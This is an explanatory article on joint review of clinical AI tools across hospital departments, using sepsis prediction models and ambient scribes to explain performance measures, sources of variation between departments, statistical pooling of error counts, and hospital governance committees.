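# How hospital departments review AI tools together

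## What joint review of AI tools in a hospital involves

In a joint review of AI tools, several hospital departments examine together how well their shared software works and decide where staff may rely on it. Suppose a hospital runs one sepsis alert on all its wards. (Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early.) The emergency physicians trust the alert because it has several times flagged a patient who looked well but was ill. The nurses on a surgical ward dismiss it because for weeks they have watched it go off on patients who were recovering normally from their operations. Both conclusions are reasonable given the patients each group has seen, but neither group has heard about the other's experience. When a patient moves from the emergency department to the surgical ward, the nurses there dismiss alerts that the emergency physicians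 would have acted on.

### Two kinds of tool

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) divides AI in health care into two general types, predictive and generative, which can overlap. A predictive tool gives a patient a risk score or raises an alert. Examples include sepsis warnings and software that estimates which patients will miss an appointment. A generative tool writes text using a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. A common example is the ambient scribe, which records the conversation between physician and patient and drafts the visit note for the physician to correct and sign.

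Predictive and generative tools need different checks. Reviewers can check a sepsis alert against whether the patient had sepsis. A visit note has no single correct version, so someone has to compare it with the conversation and look for anything the software left out or made up. The American Hospital Association (AHA) faces the same difficulty in its yearly technology survey. Its 2025 questionnaire gives "sensitivity or specificity" as examples of accuracy for predictive tools, but "usefulness of generated text" for generative ones (AHA, 2025). Usefulness is a looser standard, because a physician may find a draft note very useful and still miss a wrong dose in it.

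### Terms for performance and error

Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value all come from the same counts. In an invented example, 1,000 patients pass through an emergency department and 50 of them have sepsis. The tool raises an alert for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the 950 who do not have sepsis.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool catches: 40 of 50, or 80%.
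- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool correctly leaves alone: 855 of 950, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be right: 40 of 135, or about 30%.

A seller can truthfully advertise a tool's 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity while a nurse using it finds that seven in ten alerts are false. The measure closest to her experience is positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, which depends on how common the condition is among the patients on her ward.

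Any of these values can change. Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time as patients, data, clinical practice or the software change. In hospital surveys, bias means that a tool works less well for some groups of patients than for others, for instance by raising more false alarms for one race. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The emergency physicians in the example are at risk of this, and the surgical nurses are at risk of the opposite. A near miss is an error that could have harmed a patient but did not, such as an invented allergy in a draft note that a pharmacist notices in time.

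### The chain of review

Joint review links five kinds of work. First, the hospital tests a tool's performance on its own patients rather than relying on the seller's figures (local testing). It may do this through a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live data but the staff treating the patients cannot see its output. Once the tool is in use, staff report problems through the hospital's ordinary safety report, which has a field called the AI flag for marking events that may involve an AI tool. For reports that deserve a closer look, the hospital holds an AI morbidity and mortality review, a structured, blame-free meeting in which several professions reconstruct one error or near miss. The review body, the standing group from several departments that approves, restricts, pauses or retires AI tools, then reaches one judgement from the test results, reports and case findings. Its members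 enter that judgement in the tool record, the entry in the hospital's inventory that states what the tool is for, where staff may and may not rely on it, and which named clinician answers for its use in practice (the clinical owner).

After its review, the hospital with the sepsis alert might record that emergency staff should act on the alert at once and that surgical staff should confirm it with a second sign of infection. Or it might switch the alert off on the surgical ward until somebody has tested it there. Hospitals have published little about complete reviews of this kind, and the evidence for several of the steps comes from older research into patient safety and group decisions.

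A regulator's approval serves a different purpose from joint review. A regulator judges a product for a stated purpose, largely on evidence the maker supplies, and cannot know how a particular surgical ward will staff its night shift or respond to the product's alerts. Everson and colleagues report widespread concern that performance in early validation studies may not carry over into practice, and they name evaluation on a hospital's own patients as one remedy. Some AI tools used in hospitals also do not count as medical devices.

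Automatic monitoring is also narrower than joint review. Monitoring software can recalculate a model's positive predictive value every week and send a warning when it falls, but it cannot establish that nurses stopped reading the alert in March, or that the fall began when the laboratory changed how it enters results. People on the wards and in the laboratory know these things. The review body can use the monitoring figures as evidence, but it still has to find the cause and decide what to do.

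### How widely hospitals use AI

The most recent national figures come from the AHA's 2025 survey, which 55% of the non-federal acute care hospitals in its sample answered. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed responses from 2,203 of these hospitals and found that 81% used some form of AI, 77% used generative tools and 69% used predictive ones. Ambient scribes were the most common application, used by 73% of hospitals, followed by tools that predict inpatients' risks, used by 70%. Hospitals with at least one application reported about nine of the sixteen on the survey's list, and one application may involve several products.

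The share of hospitals using generative AI integrated with the electronic health record, the hospital's main patient database, nearly doubled from 31.5% in 2024, as reported by Everson and colleagues, to 61% in 2025. Including other generative AI tools in the 2025 figure alone would make the share seem to have more than doubled. For predictive tools, a federal count gives 71% for 2024, but the 69% for 2025 does not show a decline because the two counts treat "don't know" answers differently. The federal analysts left out hospitals that gave this answer, whereas Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users.

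A hospital also gives the AHA the same answer about AI use whether one clinic has an ambient scribe or every physician has one. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade site, cites a Deloitte report in which about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in select areas and only 2% ran it across the whole enterprise.

In January and February 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US physicians, surveyed 1,692 physicians, about a quarter of them in hospital practice. AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% use AI in their practices. However, the chart in AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) labels the 81% "awareness or use", combining the 72% who work with at least one AI application and the 9% who are unsure which ones their practice offers. The most common application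 was summarizing medical research, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. The unsure group, down from 18% in 2024, matters for joint review because physicians who do not know that a tool is running can hardly report its errors.

### How many hospitals evaluate their tools

The figures on evaluation are older and cover only predictive tools. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, September 2025), a federal brief, analysed the 2024 AHA survey and is the source of the 71% above. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% had evaluated it for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after installation. A specific committee or task force was named as accountable for evaluation by 66%, and division or department leaders by 60%. Three-quarters named more than one party,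 but the AHA did not ask whether those parties review tools together.

An earlier analysis looks far less reassuring. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes a study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, which used the 2023 AHA survey and found that 61% of hospitals had evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The 61% figure covers only hospitals with such models (MedTech Dive), and the tests used the health systems' own data (Healthcare Dive).

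The two analyses put evaluation for accuracy at 61% and, a year later, 82%, and evaluation for bias at 44% and 74%, but the survey question does not support reading these differences as a one-year jump. In both years the AHA asked what share of a hospital's models had been evaluated on data "from your hospital or health system", and offered the answers all, most, some, few, none and don't know. The 82% includes every hospital that answered "few", "some", "most" or "all". Chang and colleagues also give a stricter count of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models, and for 2023 that count is very close to the earlier study's figures.

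| Survey year | Analysis | Share of models evaluated | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nong's study, as McDill reports it | Not stated | 61% | 44% |
| 2023 | Chang and colleagues | At least a few | 80% | 73% |
| 2023 | Chang and colleagues | All or most | 63% | 44% |
| 2024 | Chang and colleagues | At least a few | 82% | 74% |
| 2024 | Chang and colleagues | All or most | 71% | 57% |
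| 2024 | Everson and colleagues | All or most | 66% | 53% |

On a like-for-like basis, the share of hospitals that evaluate at least a few models hardly changed, while the share that evaluate all or most of them rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. This comparison covers only two years, between which the response rate fell from 58% to 51% and the AHA changed the format of the question that identifies users of predictive AI. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by hospital size, ownership and similar traits, but such weights cannot correct for hospitals that did not respond because they had little evaluation to report. The results also depend on the analyst's choices. Everson and colleagues used the same 2024 survey but counted a wider group of hospitals as users, and their figures, in the last row of the table, are 4 to 5 points lower.

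"Evaluated" is a broad term here. The 82% would include a hospital that has tested only one of its ten predictive tools and, going by the wording of the question, one whose parent system ran the test at a sister hospital. The AHA does not ask when the test took place, what the results were, or whether anyone broke them down by department. In the hospital with the sepsis alert, a single test on all patients together would count as evaluation but could hide the difference that divides the two departments.

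In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had evaluated them for bias, even though the AHA asks for the survey to be answered by the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology. The 15% and the 82% appear to be shares of the same total. If so, only about 3% of hospitals said they had tested none of their models for accuracy. The larger problem may be that the information exists in the hospital but does not reach the person who needs it.

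Everson and colleagues also found that about 47% of hospitals using predictive models had applied all three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after installation) to most or all of their models, while 33% had applied none of them that widely. They describe the second group as having followed none of the practices. Their measure doesn't support that description, because the group would also include any hospital that had tested only some of its models.

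Resources explain part of the variation. The brief's breakdown by hospital type, which matches the stricter count, shows that 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems had evaluated their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. For bias, the shares were 62% and 31%. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that Nong and her colleagues suggest hospitals may forgo robust evaluation because of its cost, or because they lack technical capacity or financial incentive, underestimate the possible harm, or believe nobody requires it.

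None of these analyses gives a national figure on the evaluation of generative tools. The AHA asked about evaluation in 2025, separately for predictive and generative tools, but Richwine and colleagues report on use and on where the tools came from, not on evaluation. AHA's *2026 American Hospital Association Information Technology (IT) Survey* (2026) keeps the questions on evaluation and adds agentic AI, software that completes tasks such as scheduling on its own. It also separates sepsis algorithms in routine use from those still in a pilot. It no longer asks for what share of its tools a hospital makes information on development, testing and intended use available to the staff who work with them.

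## Why a tool can be reliable in one department and not in another

An emergency department and a surgical ward that disagree about a sepsis alert may run the same software with the same settings and still get very different shares of correct alerts. That share depends on how common the condition is among a department's patients, what other medical problems they have, which data reach the software and when, when in the stay the alert appears, and how staff respond to it. Most of the evidence on these causes comes from sepsis models, because hundreds of US hospitals use them and university researchers have tested them repeatedly.

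### How common the condition is

A tool's positive predictive value (PPV) depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence of the condition, meaning the share of patients who have it:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all patients who have the condition and trigger an alert. The denominator is the share of all patients who trigger an alert, whether or not they have the condition. Suppose the hypothetical sepsis alert from the earlier example, which has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, runs in three departments that each treat 1,000 patients.

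| Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 (2%) | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 5 (0.5%) | 4 | about 100 | 4% |

The number of correct alerts falls from 80 to 4, but the number of false alerts barely changes, because most patients in every department don't have sepsis and the alert goes off for a tenth of those patients. Where 0.5% of patients have sepsis, staff would check about 26 patients to find one case. To get the PPV there to 47%, the seller would have to raise specificity from 90% to about 99.5%. The absence of an alert is more reassuring there, because about 0.1% of patients without an alert have sepsis, compared with 2.4% where 10% of patients have it.

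A published PPV therefore applies only to a similar group of patients. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026) tested several sepsis models at a 450-bed hospital in Mallorca, including BIAlert, which their own group had developed. They report that BIAlert had a sensitivity of 83.6%, a specificity of 91.6% and a PPV of 73%. By the formula, these figures are consistent only if about 21% of the test episodes involved sepsis, but the rate in the hospital's whole cohort was 5.4%. At that rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 36%.

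### The Epic sepsis model and its successor

Epic Systems, a large seller of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on past data from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The data covered 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. With the alert set at a score of 6 or higher, the model raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Sepsis was present in 843 of the hospitalizations with alerts, a PPV of 12%.

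The main measure in this and most later studies is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The Michigan result was 0.63, while Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is, so it is useful for comparing hospitals but does not show how many of a nurse's alerts will be false.

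Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. They disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. A member of the research team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the team considered imprecise.

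Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) looked for reasons why the Epic sepsis model's results varied. They measured its performance at nine networked hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022 (*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

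Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital from the research team. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis had the lowest values, 0.54 and 0.56, and the two with the least sepsis (4.0% and 4.8%) both reached 0.72. The hospitals in between followed this pattern less consistently. One with 8.2% sepsis reached 0.70, while another with 6.5% reached only 0.60. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effect of sepsis rates from the effects of cancer and multiple illness, since the sickest patients tend to have all three.

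In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each customer can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports how it performed in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The table compares the four systems, each at the score threshold that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

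| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. The original's AUROC had ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, depending on the site. Epic told the researchers in August 2025 that more than 100 organizations still ran the original, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals ran the new version.

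These differences remained even though all four systems had adjusted the new version to their own patients before switching it on. If a review body at Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, the tool would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to reach that share. One measure is also not enough. In the last two rows of the table, MetroHealth had a higher AUROC than Oregon but a lower PPV, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

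### Case mix

A tool's sensitivity and specificity change with case mix, the combination of illnesses, ages and severity among a department's patients, although the formula for PPV treats both as fixed. A model can easily tell a septic patient from a healthy young adult with a sprained ankle. Patients recovering from surgery are harder to classify because an operation alone can raise temperature, heart rate and white cell count.

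Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured this effect in a silent trial of the second Epic model. The trial covered 198,494 encounters in 2024 at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Among emergency patients whom triage nurses had rated less urgent, 0.1% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.95. Among those rated as needing immediate care, 18.2% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.74. The AUROC also varied by type of unit. For predictions of sepsis within the next eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on inpatient wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

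The Mallorca study suggests that a tool may be less reliable in some departments because fewer measurements there distinguish patients who have the condition from those who don't. Borges-Sa and colleagues compared 61 routine measurements between patients with and without sepsis in each of nine services. In the emergency department 95% of the measurements differed, and in intensive care 38%. Only lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, differed in all nine services. The white cell count, a standard sign of infection, did not differ between the groups in oncology, plausibly because chemotherapy also changes it. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast between services, since a statistical test is more likely to miss a real difference in a service with few patients.

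BIAlert had an AUROC of 0.975 in the emergency department, 0.945 on surgical wards, 0.880 on other medical wards and 0.857 in intensive care, so surgical wards are not always a difficult setting. The intensive care figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.945. Although the model ranked patients least well in intensive care, its PPV was highest there, with 87.5% of alerts correct, because sepsis was so common. By the formula, roughly three-quarters of the intensive care episodes in the test involved it.

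Other predictive tools vary in similar ways. In the studies Patel and colleagues collected, Epic's patient deterioration index had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.85 across seven hospitals in one study. Epic's readmission model reached 0.76 among general inpatients at one hospital but 0.51, no better than chance, among 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics as outpatients. Its end-of-life index reached 0.82 among people aged 65 or older and 0.71 to 0.73 in two groups of cancer patients. These comparisons mix differences between patients with differences between hospitals, so they cannot show how much of the variation is due to case mix.

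Case mix can also change within one hospital over time, which is one source of drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the original Epic model before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Alerts jumped after the pandemic began even though the hospitals had fewer patients (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so relatively healthy surgical patients stayed away, while patients with severe infections arrived.

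### Missing and late data

A model can only use what staff and laboratories have already entered. The second Epic model gives erratic scores during a patient's first hour if the laboratory has not yet reported a complete blood count, and Epic recommends discarding those scores. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If these patients count as missed, the sensitivity of 60% falls to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

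The researchers link the differences between sites to clinical routines, patient numbers and access to a laboratory. Departments within one hospital can differ in the same ways. An emergency department that draws blood at triage will have usable scores sooner than a ward that sends its samples with the next porter round.

A tool also needs a rule for handling missing data, and that rule may suit some departments better than others. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues had the model assume that a patient was breathing room air if the record had no entry for oxygen delivery. This default is sensible if nurses chart oxygen whenever they give it. On a ward that charts late, the model would treat a patient on oxygen as if they were breathing room air.

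In Mallorca, staff recorded the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, in only 14.4% of cases. If nurses in one department record it for every patient and those in another only when a patient worries them, a blank field means different things in the two departments. Local testing can detect this effect only if reviewers look at each department's results and ask how its staff enter data.

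### The point in the stay at which the alert appears

An alert helps most if it comes before the physician has recognized the problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how often the original Epic model's alerts came that early in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

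| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent accuracy came from physicians who had already begun treatment. Some of the drop may also be because early predictions use less data, as the researchers found significantly fewer orders on record at that stage.

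The same alert is therefore harder to get right in an emergency department, before anyone has examined the patient, than on a ward on day three, when the record contains test results and perhaps an antibiotic prescription. Ward staff may find the alert accurate but learn nothing from it.

The second version appears to depend less on treatment orders, but its two evaluations differ on how much less. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 and stayed between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues, using the same definition of sepsis, found no fall when they cut off predictions at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when the cutoff was the first lactate order. A hospital cannot assume it will see the same small drop as the four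 systems, because its staff may have different habits in ordering lactate.

Timing also affects which alerts count as correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many validation studies count each patient once, although the software issues a new score every few minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted both ways. If an alert is correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, staff at the four systems would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case. If sepsis at any later time in the stay counts, they would have to evaluate 4 to 8. Emergency physicians, who must decide immediately whether to give antibiotics, face odds close to the four-hour figure. A ward team that uses alerts to build a watchlist can accept the looser standard. Alerts were most frequent just after admission, and silencing repeats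 for eight hours substantially reduced their number but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

### What staff do with the output

An alert adds little where staff already act quickly. In the 2021 Michigan study, the model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. These were the patients whose treatment an alert could have changed. A department that treats sepsis promptly would have fewer of them, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity were the same.

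Staff behaviour also affects the measurements. Researchers commonly identify sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which combine organ dysfunction with a suspected infection, and they infer the suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts an emergency physician to order both, her patient is more likely to count as septic, and the alert as correct. If a surgical nurse dismisses the same alert and nobody orders anything, an infected patient may never be counted, and the alert is recorded as false. Staff who trust or distrust the alerts can therefore produce figures that seem to justify their view.

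Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this effect may have inflated the accuracy they measured. The switch to the new version is unlikely to have distorted the counts, because sepsis rates at the four systems stayed at their earlier level afterward and the old version had already been sending alerts in the same way. However, alerts from both versions may have influenced what physicians ordered. Early treatment can also lower the measured accuracy, because antibiotics that prevent organ failure make a correct alert look false. A silent trial avoids both problems because staff cannot react to the alerts.

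Few studies of health care AI measure workflow or analyse patient subgroups. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) reviewed 275 publications and found measures of workflow or process in 13 (4.7%) and analyses of equity or patient subgroups in 20 (7.3%). The review favoured publications on implementation and prospective testing, which should be more likely to include such measures.

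### The same causes in generative tools

The studies above all test predictive tools, so we can only infer how far their results apply to generative ones. Most of the causes have a plausible counterpart in an ambient scribe. Its case mix is the mix of conversations it transcribes, and a follow-up visit with one patient is easier to transcribe than a geriatric consultation with two relatives and an interpreter. How often its notes contain a wrong dose depends partly on how often the clinic discusses doses. Findings that a surgeon writes down without saying them aloud are missing data for the scribe. A physician who corrects the draft right after the visit will catch errors that a colleague who corrects twenty drafts in the evening will miss.

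The practical measure of an AI scribe's reliability is its fault rate, the share of drafts in a random sample in which reviewers find a serious error. Checking drafts takes time, so a department will rarely check enough to learn much on its own.

### What pooling departments' counts adds and what it hides

Suppose six departments each check 60 drafts from the same scribe. A department that finds no faults may still have a fault rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that n drafts are all faultless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with finding no faults, which is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 60 drafts the upper limit is 5%, or one faulty draft in twenty. If all six departments find no faults, the limit for their 360 drafts combined is 0.8%.

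Pooling also makes it more likely that somebody will notice a rare fault. A fault that affects 1% of drafts has a 45% chance of appearing at least once in 60 drafts and a 97% chance in 360. These calculations assume that the drafts are a random sample and that faults occur independently. Sixty drafts from two physicians with similar habits contain less information than sixty from thirty physicians.

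Now suppose that the fault occurs only in the geriatric clinic, where it affects 6% of drafts. The average across six departments is 1%, so a report that gives only the total would show three or four faults in 360 drafts, and readers could not tell that all of them affected the clinic's patients. Reviewers can prevent this with no extra work by recording the department next to each fault. They also need enough drafts from each department. If they take ten from each, 60 in all, the probability of finding the geriatric fault at all is 46%, compared with 98% if they take all 60 from the clinic.

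In the silent trial at Mass General Brigham, the overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, 0.80 among direct admissions and 0.84 among patients admitted after an operation. The overall figure was higher than all three because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Most of those patients were easy to rank below a septic inpatient, so including them raised the overall AUROC without making the tool more useful on the wards.

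For patients admitted after an operation, the result also depended heavily on the definition of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.91 under the US government's criteria for hospital quality reporting and 0.60 under its criteria for public health surveillance, though the two groups contained only 55 and 199 cases. A surgical department would learn very little from the overall AUROC of 0.89.

Pooling can also hide useful information. In the Mallorca data, the Glasgow Coma Scale did not separate septic from other patients across the whole hospital, but it did in eight of the nine services. A developer who chose inputs using only the hospital-wide analysis might have left it out.

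### Partial pooling

Reviewers do not have to choose between six unstable figures and one misleading average. In partial pooling, they estimate each department's rate from its own count but move it some way toward the rate they would expect in general. One simple method adds imaginary cases to each department's results. If experience suggests that about 1% of drafts contain the fault, reviewers might add one fault and 100 drafts:

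Estimated rate = (faults found + 1) / (drafts checked + 100)

The estimated rate adds 100 imaginary drafts, one of them with a fault, to a department's real drafts. A department with 4 faults in 60 drafts has a raw rate of 6.7% and an estimated rate of 5/160, or 3.1%. A department with no faults in 60 has a raw rate of zero and an estimated rate of 1/160, or 0.6%. Both estimates are closer to 1% than the raw rates are, because chance can strongly affect a rate based on only 60 drafts. With 600 real drafts, the imaginary ones would matter much less.

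The added cases, which statisticians call a prior, are justified only if reviewers have no particular reason, before counting, to expect more faults in one department than in another. If the geriatric clinic is the only one that works with interpreters, they do have a reason, and moving its rate toward the others would partly erase the difference they are looking for. If the clinic's true rate were 6%, its estimate would be 2.9% on average.

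Reviewers also choose how much weight to give the prior. If they keep the expected rate at 1% but give it the weight of 20 drafts, the estimate for 4 faults in 60 rises to just over 5%. If they give it the weight of 1,000, the estimate falls to 1.3%. They can calculate the weight from how much the departments differ, but with only six departments the result will be rough. All departments must also count faults by the same standard, or the method will average rates that measure different things.

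Partial pooling is therefore more useful for deciding where to check next than for concluding that a tool is reliable in a department. Reviewers can separately calculate how likely a count would be if nothing were wrong. If the true fault rate is 1%, a given department has about a 0.3% chance of finding four or more faults in 60 drafts, and the chance that at least one of six departments does so is about 2%. A count of four is therefore worth investigating, even though the partially pooled estimate is only 3.1%.

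### Repeated looks at the data

A review body that tests a new sample from each tool every month will eventually see a bad result by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46% for one department, with twelve tests, and over 97% for six departments, with 72. The chance rises more slowly when each test covers all the data collected so far, because each test reuses earlier data, but it still reaches about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten.

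Reviewers who demand stronger evidence will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real faults. The next table assumes a normal fault rate of 1% and six departments that each check 60 new drafts a month.

| Faults in 60 drafts that trigger an alarm | At least one false alarm in a year, six departments | Chance of catching a 6% fault rate in one month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | nearly 100% | 88% |
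| 3 or more | 80% | 71% |
| 4 or more | 20% | 49% |

Published guidance offers little help in choosing a threshold for action. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommend monitoring after installation, but that methods and thresholds are weakly standardized and there is little evidence from routine care. A hospital therefore has to set its own threshold, and it should do so before anyone sees the counts, because a threshold chosen afterwards no longer has the error rate that reviewers calculated.

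The choice depends partly on what an alarm leads to. If it switches off a tool that a ward relies on, false alarms are disruptive. If it only leads someone to check another 60 drafts, the hospital can tolerate more of them. Suppose reviewers act only when a department has three or more faults in its monthly sample and again in a second, new sample. The chance of acting on a false alarm during the year falls from 80% to under 4%, and the chance of confirming a real 6% fault rate in a given month is about 50%.

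## Who reviews the tools, and how a tool is reviewed before use

A hospital that tests its tools department by department needs people to choose the thresholds, read the results and switch off a tool that fails. Hospitals have given this work to different kinds of groups. Most published accounts of these groups are charters or interviews with the executives who run them, and they contain no figures on which arrangement catches more faulty tools.

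### One central committee

Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* sets out who reviews AI for patient care and hospital operations. Apart from the chairs and executive sponsors, the committee's core members come from nine units: physician informatics, nursing informatics, pathology informatics, radiology informatics, the chief medical office, the innovation office, ethics, information technology and quality. Informatics staff are often clinicians who also work on the hospital's computer systems. Pharmacy and research have seats but no vote. Lawyers, compliance staff and the patient experience office attend as guests when needed.

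At least six of the nine units must be present for a vote, and every voting member present has to agree. One doubtful radiologist can therefore stop a tool, but the committee could also approve a tool for nurses at a meeting that nursing informatics missed. The committee can endorse a tool or defer it. It has no budget for the tools, but the IT department seeks its guidance before committing staff and money. Members meet for 90 minutes a month and do further work between meetings. Before the committee considers a request, the co-chairs meet the person making it, check whether the hospital or one of its vendors already has something similar, and find out whether the necessary data exist.

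*Establishing a Hospital Artificial Intelligence Committee to Improve Patient Care* (2022) describes an earlier committee at the James A. Haley Veterans' Hospital in Tampa, Florida, whose charter was approved in July 2021. The article lists seven subcommittees, including ones on ethics, data sharing and 3D printing. One subcommittee evaluates the relevance, usability, risks, regulation, technical requirements and cost of commercial clinical products. It was still evaluating a few pathology and radiology products when the article was published, so the article reports no results.

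*Making AI Guidance a Part of Digital Health Governance* (Cheney, 2025) describes Yale New Haven Health's decision to review AI tools within its existing digital governance structure rather than create a separate one. Lee Schwamm, its chief digital health officer, told Cheney that about 15% of the system's digital applications openly used AI and that the share could reach 60% within a year, when two parallel structures would make little sense. An advisory committee within the existing structure can send a tool on to deployment, return it for more work or decline it. Schwamm chairs the committee, and Cheney's list of members includes the chief officers for information, data analytics and quality, a vice president for clinical applications, and experts who build and install AI tools, but no ward nurse or pharmacist.

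### Subgroups, local decisions and a separate testing team

*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), describes how Bryan Health, a US health system, divides the review among five subgroups by expertise: clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics. A workgroup of the subgroups' leaders first decides whether a proposed tool needs all five reviews. If it does, each subgroup works through 12 questions it has written, and the workgroup combines the findings into one risk profile for the people who will install the tool. At the time of the white paper, Bryan Health was still working out how to oversee tools after installation.

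Emory Healthcare in Atlanta encourages its clinical specialties to set up their own AI governance because they know best what they need, its chief AI officer, Nabile Safdar, told Becker's Hospital Review. The specialties escalate a case if it involves any of several triggers, including AI that acts on its own with patients, agentic software, a conflict of interest and unauthorized use of AI.

The sepsis alert that divides the emergency department and the surgical ward meets none of these four triggers, because it goes to clinicians rather than patients and takes no action itself. Under these triggers alone, an emergency department could adopt the alert without consulting the surgeons who would later receive the department's patients. A hospital that copies Emory could add a trigger for any tool whose output reaches staff in a second department.

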